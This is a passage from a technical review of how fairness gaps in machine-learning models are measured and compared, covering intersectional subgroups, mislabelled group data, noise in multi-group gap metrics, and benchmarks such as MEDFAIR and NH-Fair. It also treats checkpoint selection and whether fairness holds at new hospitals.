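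The result for 9 of the 12 pairs is less certain than the individual differences. Small groups vary more by chance, so Movva and colleagues repeated the comparison after shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones, and they found the same pairs. But the granular groups average about 15,000 visits, and half of them have fewer than 2,000 (own calculations). If the researchers used this average, the granular figures still contained more noise. The patients also all came from one hospital.

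Even the coarse categories depend on convention. The 2019 study of clinical risk classifies patients recorded as Hispanic by ethnicity as Hispanic, regardless of their recorded race, so its figures for Black patients exclude those who are also Hispanic.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can have no gap for sex and none for race, and still treat their combinations very differently. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers (own example):

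| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| White | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A loan model might be 20 percentage points less likely to approve Black women and White men than Black men and White women. A method that equalizes approval rates by sex and by race separately would not change this model, because it already meets both conditions. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the extreme case, where the model approves every Black man and every White woman and nobody else. They call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by accident or by design.

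Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Four attributes with two values each define 16 combinations, and 18 define 262,144 (own calculation). Kearns and colleagues point out that estimating so many rates takes surprisingly little data if the groups are large enough, but that searching through them takes too much computation. They prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no algorithm is fast in every case. This connection also suggests a practical method, in which the auditor trains an ordinary classifier to predict the bank's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the people it singles out form a group with an unusual approval rate, but such a group may exist even if the classifier fails to find it.

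In one training method, an algorithm repeatedly looks for the worst-treated group and another adjusts the model in response. On data about American communities, this method roughly equalized false-positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on 18 attributes could define, and the model's predictions were still useful.

Any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, so nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. The auditor has to decide in advance which attributes may define a group. The definition also multiplies a group's deviation from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, so very bad treatment of a small group can pass. The result for Black men in the table is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, while a group that makes up 1% of applicants and has an approval rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate gets 0.005 (own calculations).

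*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a 2019 follow-up study in which common fairness methods often met their conditions for single attributes while violating them for combinations of attributes. Few comparisons of methods would reveal these violations. *MIFair* (2026) does not directly compare its method with earlier ones because most of the earlier methods' code assumes a single sensitive attribute with two values.

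### Wrong and inferred group labels

The German credit data combines sex and marital status in one field, and the usual key to its codes is wrong. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, checked the original documentation and found that the code usually read as "female, divorced, separated or married" covers women who are not single and single men. Another code, read as "male, married or widowed", stands for single women. Of the 1,000 applicants, the 310 whom studies treat as women are a mixture of women and men, and 92 whom they treat as men are women. No correction can recover the sex of the 310, so a gap between men and women on this dataset means very little. Grouping the applicants by age, as Kenfack and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

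Records of race can also be doubtful. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) combines two American datasets. One is a survey in which people reported their own race and ethnicity. The other covers court cases, and it is unclear who determined each defendant's race. The creator of that database estimated which defendants were of Hispanic descent.

The effect of such errors is easy to work out in the simplest case. Suppose that two groups are equally large, that a share e of each carries the other group's label, and that the mislabelled people are typical of their true group. Each labelled group is then a blend, and

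measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If one group label in ten is wrong, a true gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.08. The gap shrinks much more when one group is small. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, only half of the people labelled as the minority belong to it, and the measured gap is about half the true one (own derivations). Wrong group labels can therefore make a model look fairer without any change in its predictions.

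When a dataset has no group labels, researchers can infer them. Zhang and Chunara used three image–text models to guess sex, age and race from photographs in the face datasets CelebA and UTKFace. The table shows how closely the inferred groups match the recorded labels, where 1 means the groups are identical and 0 means the match is no better than chance.

| Model | Sex, CelebA | Sex, UTKFace | Age over 35, UTKFace | White or not, UTKFace |
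|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With two equal groups and errors in both directions, this score equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of people misclassified. CLIP would then have misclassified about one person in six as over or under age 35, and a gap measured with its labels would be about two thirds of the true gap (own derivation).

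However, the mislabelled people weren't typical of their groups. Zhang and Chunara trained an ordinary classifier to recognize gender and compared its average loss across age groups. For people aged 35 or under, the loss was 0.54 if the image–text model had classified their age group correctly and 0.18 if it had misclassified them as older. For people over 35, the loss was 0.13 if they were classified correctly and 0.20 if they were misclassified as younger. If one person in six were misclassified in each group, the gap in loss would be 0.34 by recorded age and 0.35 by inferred age, whereas the formula would have predicted 0.23 by inferred age (own calculations). The errors would barely change the gap because the gender classifier's loss on younger people misclassified as older was close to its loss on older people.

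In CelebA, the inferred labels could even exaggerate a gap. A classifier for blond hair had an average loss of 1.23 on blond men whom the image–text models labeled as men, and almost zero on blond men whom they labeled as women. Grouping by inferred sex would leave the men on whom the classifier did well out of the male group. Zhang and Chunara see this as an advantage, because the labels pick out the people on whom the classifier does badly, and training can then give them more weight. It is a drawback for measuring a gap, unless the aim is to measure how well the classifier works on people who look male.

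Banks and auditors often have to infer group membership because the law restricts asking. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are home loans, for which lenders must collect race, ethnicity and sex, and voluntary tests of a lender's own compliance. In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would work. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed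 extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

### One number for many groups

When there are more than two groups, researchers usually report the largest rate minus the smallest, as Fairlearn does. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same rule for groups that combine race and sex. This gap grows with the number of groups, even when the model treats all groups equally.

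Suppose a model's true-positive rate is 80% in every group, and the test data contains 50 true positives from each. A group's measured rate then has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

The largest and smallest of several such rates differ on average by 1.13 standard errors for two groups, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. The table compares this difference with the average gap over all pairs of groups and with the lowest group rate (own calculations).

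| Number of groups | Largest minus smallest | Average over all pairs | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

All of these gaps come from chance. For the same perfectly fair model, the measured disparity would be nearly three times as large with ten groups as with two. Worst-group accuracy is also affected, since the lowest of ten rates is likely to be lower than the lowest of two. In practice, dividing the same people into more groups also makes each group smaller, which widens the gap further. If the bank split its 100 repayers into ten groups of ten, the expected gap from chance alone would be about 0.37 (own calculation).

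The average over pairs doesn't grow with the number of groups, but it can be small even when the model serves one group badly. If nine groups have a true-positive rate of 90% and one has 50%, the largest-minus-smallest gap is 0.40 and the average over pairs is 0.08 (own calculation). Reporting each group's rate and size avoids having to choose between the largest-minus-smallest gap, which is too sensitive to noise, and the average, which may miss serious harm to a few people. Researchers can also estimate the noise by shuffling the group labels among people with the same true label and recomputing the gap many times. If the original gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, it isn't evidence of disparity.

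### Varying the choices systematically

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured the combined effect of these decisions. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats a study under every plausible combination of choices. They predicted which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance, and measured disparity between racial groups by the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

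The study trained 61,440 models, one for each combination of nine design decisions, such as which features to use and where to set the threshold. It then scored each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The 28 ways combine three decisions: whether to compare White people with everyone else or all racial groups with one another, whether to leave certain groups out of the test data, and which of seven populations to test on, for example only Los Angeles or only citizens.

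Simson and colleagues scored each model under different evaluations, and for 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared all groups on the full test data, one model they examined closely had a gap of 0.64 and another had a gap of 1.00. Each had a gap of zero under at least one other evaluation. Simson and colleagues call picking the evaluation with the best score "fairness hacking." Others have used the term for picking the most flattering measure, but the measure was the same in all of these evaluations.

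Very small groups probably account for much of this spread. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data and the two smallest together 0.33%, and testing on a single city makes the small groups smaller still. Suppose only one member of a group has a positive label in the test data. The group's true-positive rate is then either 0 or 1, depending on the prediction for that person. If every other group has a rate of 0.7, the largest-minus-smallest gap is 0.7 or 0.3. Merging all minorities into one group removes that noise but hides differences between them. The 94.5% figure therefore shows how unreliable the usual gap is with tiny groups, not that a careful evaluator with groups of reasonable size could get any result at all.

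A wide spread also doesn't prove that models change rank, because all their scores could move together. There is some evidence that rankings do change. FairTFM compared well with retrained simpler models when the sensitive attribute was gender, but less well when it was age. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much fairness measures disagree under different groupings and thresholds. One of its face datasets has no demographic labels, so results on that dataset can show how the measures behave but not how a model treats real groups.

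*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) has the most direct comparison. It tests three methods on American census tasks and measures disparity across combinations of attributes. The table gives the average change relative to ordinary training, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of cases flagged because overall performance looks acceptable while harm to a subgroup gets worse.

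| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Worst-group accuracy | Flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mixing | +0.16 | +0.41 | +0.10 | 30.7% |
| Reweighing | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.13 | 1.4% |
| Protected-group mixing | −1.03 | +0.14 | −1.13 | 3.1% |

Feature mixing ranks first on accuracy and worst-group accuracy but last on the equalized-odds gap, where reweighing ranks first. The average differences between these two methods are under one point, so either ranking could be due to chance. The flagged cases are harder to dismiss as chance, because they make up nearly a third of all the cases that used feature mixing. In each of them, the model had become worse for a subgroup, but someone who looked only at the overall figures would have approved it.

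## Whether reported gains survive stronger baselines and new data

A fairness method can beat ordinary training in one paper and lose to it in another. The method's developers may have tuned it carefully but left ordinary training at its default settings, or compared the two at different levels of disparity. Even a real gain may not hold on new data, such as data from a bank's new branch in another town or from a hospital using a model that another hospital trained.

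### When ordinary training gets the same tuning

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten collections of medical images, from chest X-rays to brain scans. They trained more than 7,000 models and ranked the methods separately for each dataset and sensitive attribute. No method did significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the AUC gap between groups. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and ignores groups, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, but not by a significant margin.

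A method can fail this test and still be useful. With 11 methods and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a method would have to rank about 3.4 places above ordinary training on average to pass (own calculation), so one that helped modestly on most datasets would fail.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduces NH-Fair, a later benchmark with more tuning and a wider range of images. It tests 13 methods, including resampling, adversarial methods, penalties on gaps between groups and last-layer retraining. Training starts from ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. The developers allowed 100 to 200 searches over optimizers, learning rates and other settings for each pair of method and dataset, and averaged results over five runs. The benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

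A method does no harm, by their definition, if every group a satisfies

error of the new model on group a ≤ error of ordinary training on group a

This rules out levelling down, because the better-served group must not do worse. As a strong baseline, the developers chose the ordinary model closest to an ideal point, defined by the best result any ordinary model achieved for each group. For each other method, they used validation data to find models that improved both groups, then chose the one with the smallest gap between the groups. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense, and failing that, one that harmed both groups as little as possible.

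The table gives overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap, in percent. For the two skin datasets, it uses AUC instead of accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 50.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Constant answer | Ordinary training | RandAugment | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 68 | 86.6 / 83.8 / 6.8 | 86.7 / 83.9 / 6.8 | 68.8 / 66.0 / 4.7 |
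| UTKFace, gender | Race | 52 | 92.8 / 91.8 / 2.3 | 93.2 / 92.2 / 2.3 | 96.8 / 95.8 / 2.4 |
| FairFace, race (seven classes) | Gender | 19 | 66.8 / 66.3 / 0.9 | 68.4 / 67.7 / 1.4 | 65.6 / 64.7 / 1.8 |
| Facet, visible face | Gender | 67 | 67.6 / 64.3 / 4.3 | 67.8 / 64.9 / 3.8 | 68.4 / 63.8 / 6.0 |
| HAM10000, skin cancer | Age | 50 | 88.4 / 84.7 / 4.1 | 89.1 / 84.7 / 5.0 | not tested |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin cancer | Skin type | 50 | 89.7 / 88.4 / 2.9 | 91.3 / 90.2 / 2.5 | not tested |
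| Waterbirds, bird type | Background | 78 | 85.6 / 84.2 / 2.9 | 86.1 / 84.5 / 3.1 | 92.4 / 91.3 / 2.3 |

RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training pictures, was the only method that did no harm on any of the seven test sets. It needs no group labels, and its success fits the view of Zietlow and colleagues that more varied data helps when the problem is generalization. The paper reports consistent gains in parity from RandAugment, but the accuracy gap grew on five of the seven datasets, although by less than 0.1 points on two of them. On five datasets, the gain in overall accuracy or AUC was smaller than the standard deviation across runs of ordinary training (own comparison).

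Ordinary training could have performed even better. The main search covered only two optimizers, SGD and Adam. In a side experiment, switching to either AdamW or Adagrad raised its AUC on Fitzpatrick17k to 91.4, matching RandAugment. On Waterbirds, a deeper network raised its accuracy to 90.3%, matching the best of the 13 methods with the smaller network. RandAugment and the other methods might benefit from the same changes, so it remains unclear how ordinary training compares with them on these datasets.

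The other methods did less well. The best of them was FSCL, which pulls together the network's features for same-class pictures from different groups. It did no harm on four test sets, while the rest did no harm on three at most. Deep feature reweighting did no harm on any of the seven validation sets, but this held for only two of the test sets. If the developers used the same held-out pictures to retrain the last layer and to choose settings, the validation results would have been too favourable.

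A method can fail the no-harm test and still offer a good trade-off. On CelebA, a penalty on group gaps reduced the equalized-odds gap from 18.1 points to 6.1 and lowered accuracy by one point. Random mixing would have lowered accuracy to about 74% for the same reduction (own calculation). Both groups lost a little accuracy, which counts as harm under the benchmark, but a bank might accept that loss in return for the smaller gap.

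On HAM10000, by contrast, a model with a good AUC may still have a nearly useless decision rule. A model trained with a penalty called MCDP had an AUC of 83.0, a selection-rate gap of 0.4 points and an equalized-odds gap of 0.5. Chai and colleagues proved that both gaps can be zero together only if the predictions carry no information or the base rates are equal. If cancer were 15 points more common in the older group's pictures, the model could flag cancers at most about nine points more often than harmless growths (own calculation). AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks cases, not on the threshold.

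### Large image–text models without training

The benchmark also tested image–text models from 2025 or earlier in zero-shot use, including chat models with up to 109 billion parameters that answer questions about a picture. On UTKFace they were more accurate than ordinary training, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached 97.3% with a gap of 0.9 points. On wavy hair, none matched ordinary training. The best, Llama 4 Scout, reached 83.7% overall and 80.5% for the worse-served group.

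Some small gaps came from poor classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller accuracy gap than ordinary training on wavy hair, but it was right for 69% of pictures, hardly more often than a program that always answers "not wavy". On Facet, CLIP had a selection-rate gap of 1.1 points, but its accuracy was 33.1%. About 33% of Facet's labels are positive, so CLIP probably answered "visible" for nearly every picture (own inference). Facet is a weak test for any method, because ordinary training barely beats giving the same answer for every picture.

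Larger models were usually more accurate but not consistently fairer. From the smallest to the largest version of LLaVA, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, while the average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. For Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 75.8% and the gap fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points. The wording of the question could matter more than size. When the developers rephrased the question about wavy hair, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.8%, but its gap rose from 1.8 to 23.6 points. A test with a single prompt could have missed this difference, although the developers describe most models as broadly consistent across prompts.

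### Comparing models at the same disparity

Closing the equalized-odds gap completely, using only the yes-or-no predictions of the bank's model, lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.78. A rival method with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05 would be no better than the bank's model, which also reaches 0.80 when adjusted to allow a gap of 0.05 (own calculation). The rival's two-point advantage over the fully adjusted model would come entirely from the looser limit on the gap.

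Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that such mismatches have distorted comparisons between group thresholds and more elaborate methods. Another problem is that the methods often start from different models, so a better base model can pass for a better fairness method. To separate the two, they begin with group thresholds, an adjustment often called post-processing, and choose them to

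minimize error, subject to true-positive-rate gap ≤ r and false-positive-rate gap ≤ r

Unprocessing removes the limit r on disparity from a model trained to be fair. It lets each group's threshold vary freely and records the highest accuracy that the model's scores allow. The accuracies of different models are then comparable because none is subject to a disparity limit. Cruz and Hardt pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, then reimpose the limit at many values of r to trace a frontier from that model's scores.

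One study compared 11,000 models trained on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. For each of five American census tasks, 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method were each run with 50 random settings, with race as the sensitive attribute, divided into four groups. On every task, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity, within the margin of error.

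Fairness methods can still be useful despite this finding. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. That method was correlation removal on two tasks and a search over differently weighted training data on the third. These methods apparently helped by producing better scores before group thresholds were applied. The result may also be partly luck, since the winner was the best of 1,000 models.

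A bank needs enough borrowers to estimate these thresholds. Cruz and Hardt had hundreds of thousands of rows or more for each census task, while the bank's new branch has ten borrowers. Thresholds also work best on near-ideal scores, which ensembles of decision trees probably produce on large tables. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where a fine-tuned network's scores may be further from ideal and other methods could improve results more.

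### Which checkpoint represents a method

Training produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a paper usually reports results for one. In an invented example, the bank saves three checkpoints, and its two age groups are the same size.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, younger | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.655 | 0.01 |
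| Middle | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The middle checkpoint has the highest overall accuracy, the early one has the smallest disparity, and the late one has the highest worst-group accuracy, so the choice of checkpoint depends on the metric. The early checkpoint has the smallest disparity only because it has learned so little.

The rule for selecting a model matters even without a fairness method. Zong and colleagues applied three selection rules to ordinary training. Choosing the model on the Pareto frontier with the best worst-group AUC gave significantly better worst-group results on test data than choosing by overall performance, without a significant loss in overall AUC. Researchers who select their own method's model by worst-group performance and the baseline by overall accuracy may therefore credit the method with a gain that came from the selection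 rule.

Selection can reverse the ranking of two methods. The next table gives overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the gap from NH-Fair's results for HAM10000. GroupDRO gives the group with the highest loss more weight in training.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall AUC | 88.3 / 83.6 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 85.2 / 4.3 |
| The benchmark's fairness rules | 88.4 / 84.7 / 4.1 | 87.7 / 84.0 / 5.0 |

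Which of the two rules is used determines whether GroupDRO wins or loses on all three measures. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so neither ranking is reliable, but a paper could report either one from the same training runs.

### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reductions in disparities between patient groups carry over to new places in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They fine-tuned 3,456 ImageNet-pretrained networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. On Boston patients, several methods largely closed the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC. For enlarged hearts, for example, ordinary training produced a false-negative-rate gap of about 20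 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and training with an adversary was among the methods that closed it.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but the same wasn't true of fairness. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and weakly positive in another three.

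A gap changes whenever the move affects one group more than the other:

gap at new site = gap at old site + change in group 1's rate − change in group 2's rate

Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognize healthy patients. At Stanford, it misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about three points. Reducing the gap at Stanford even further wouldn't have prevented this.

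Some of these results rest on limited data. Of the five outside collections, only Stanford's includes race, so results for the eight combinations that involve race depend on data from one other hospital (own inference). The Vietnamese collection has about 44 images of collapsed lungs (own calculation), so its gaps for that diagnosis are very uncertain.

A hospital that has only its own data may still need to choose a model for use elsewhere. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference between these two rules, but they appear to have computed it from 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 test settings. More resamples would have made the p-value smaller without adding evidence from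 any new hospital (own observation).

Zong and colleagues also tested models on new data, training on one chest X-ray collection and testing on another, and doing the same with two sets of brain scans. Again no method significantly beat ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on data from the same source as the training data now ranked below it.

Whether fairness gaps stay the same at a new hospital depends on what has changed. If a disease is more common there, but within each group sick and healthy patients each look like their counterparts at the old hospital, then each group keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates at the same thresholds. The equalized-odds gap therefore stays the same, while the selection-rate gap may change (own derivation). If different scanners or different kinds of patients also change the images, both gaps may change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues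 (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, propose statistical tests to identify which of these relationships has changed. In two medical applications, they found cases where the real shifts were more complex than research often assumes. A correction designed for one kind of change may therefore fail, and group thresholds may need to be re-estimated with labelled local cases.

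Newer foundation models need the same tests. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides shared code for measuring the fairness of 20 foundation models on 17 medical imaging datasets, which should make such comparisons easier. Among tabular models, TabPFN was tested with biased sampling, which changed who appeared in the labelled examples, but other things also change when a bank moves to a new town. In-context learning does make one remedy easy, since the bank can replace the old examples with local ones without retraining, though it still has to check the gap between groups afterwards.

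### What a report should contain

Readers can judge a claimed gain for themselves if the paper includes enough information to rule out simpler explanations. The table lists the information they need and studies discussed earlier that left it out.

| What to report | What readers can check | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's true-positive rate, false-positive rate and accuracy | Whether one group gained or the other lost | Tanna and colleagues; Chai and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
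| Results for a constant answer and for random mixing, or at least how common each label is | Whether the model beats random substitution | Tanna and colleagues; the FairTFM paper; Huang and colleagues |
| The whole frontier, including group thresholds on the ordinary model | Whether a threshold change would have done as well | Tanna and colleagues; Wang and Russakovsky, who left out group thresholds |
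| The spread over repeated training runs | Whether another run could reverse the result | Tanna and colleagues |
| The number of people in each group with each true label | Whether a few people decide the gap | Tanna and colleagues, who don't identify the groups behind their averages |

A paper should report both the variation across training runs and the uncertainty from a limited test set. Cruz and Hardt resampled their test data, which shows how much the results depend on the people in it but not how much a model would change if they trained it again. Yang and colleagues used three random seeds, which gives only a rough idea of the variation across training runs.
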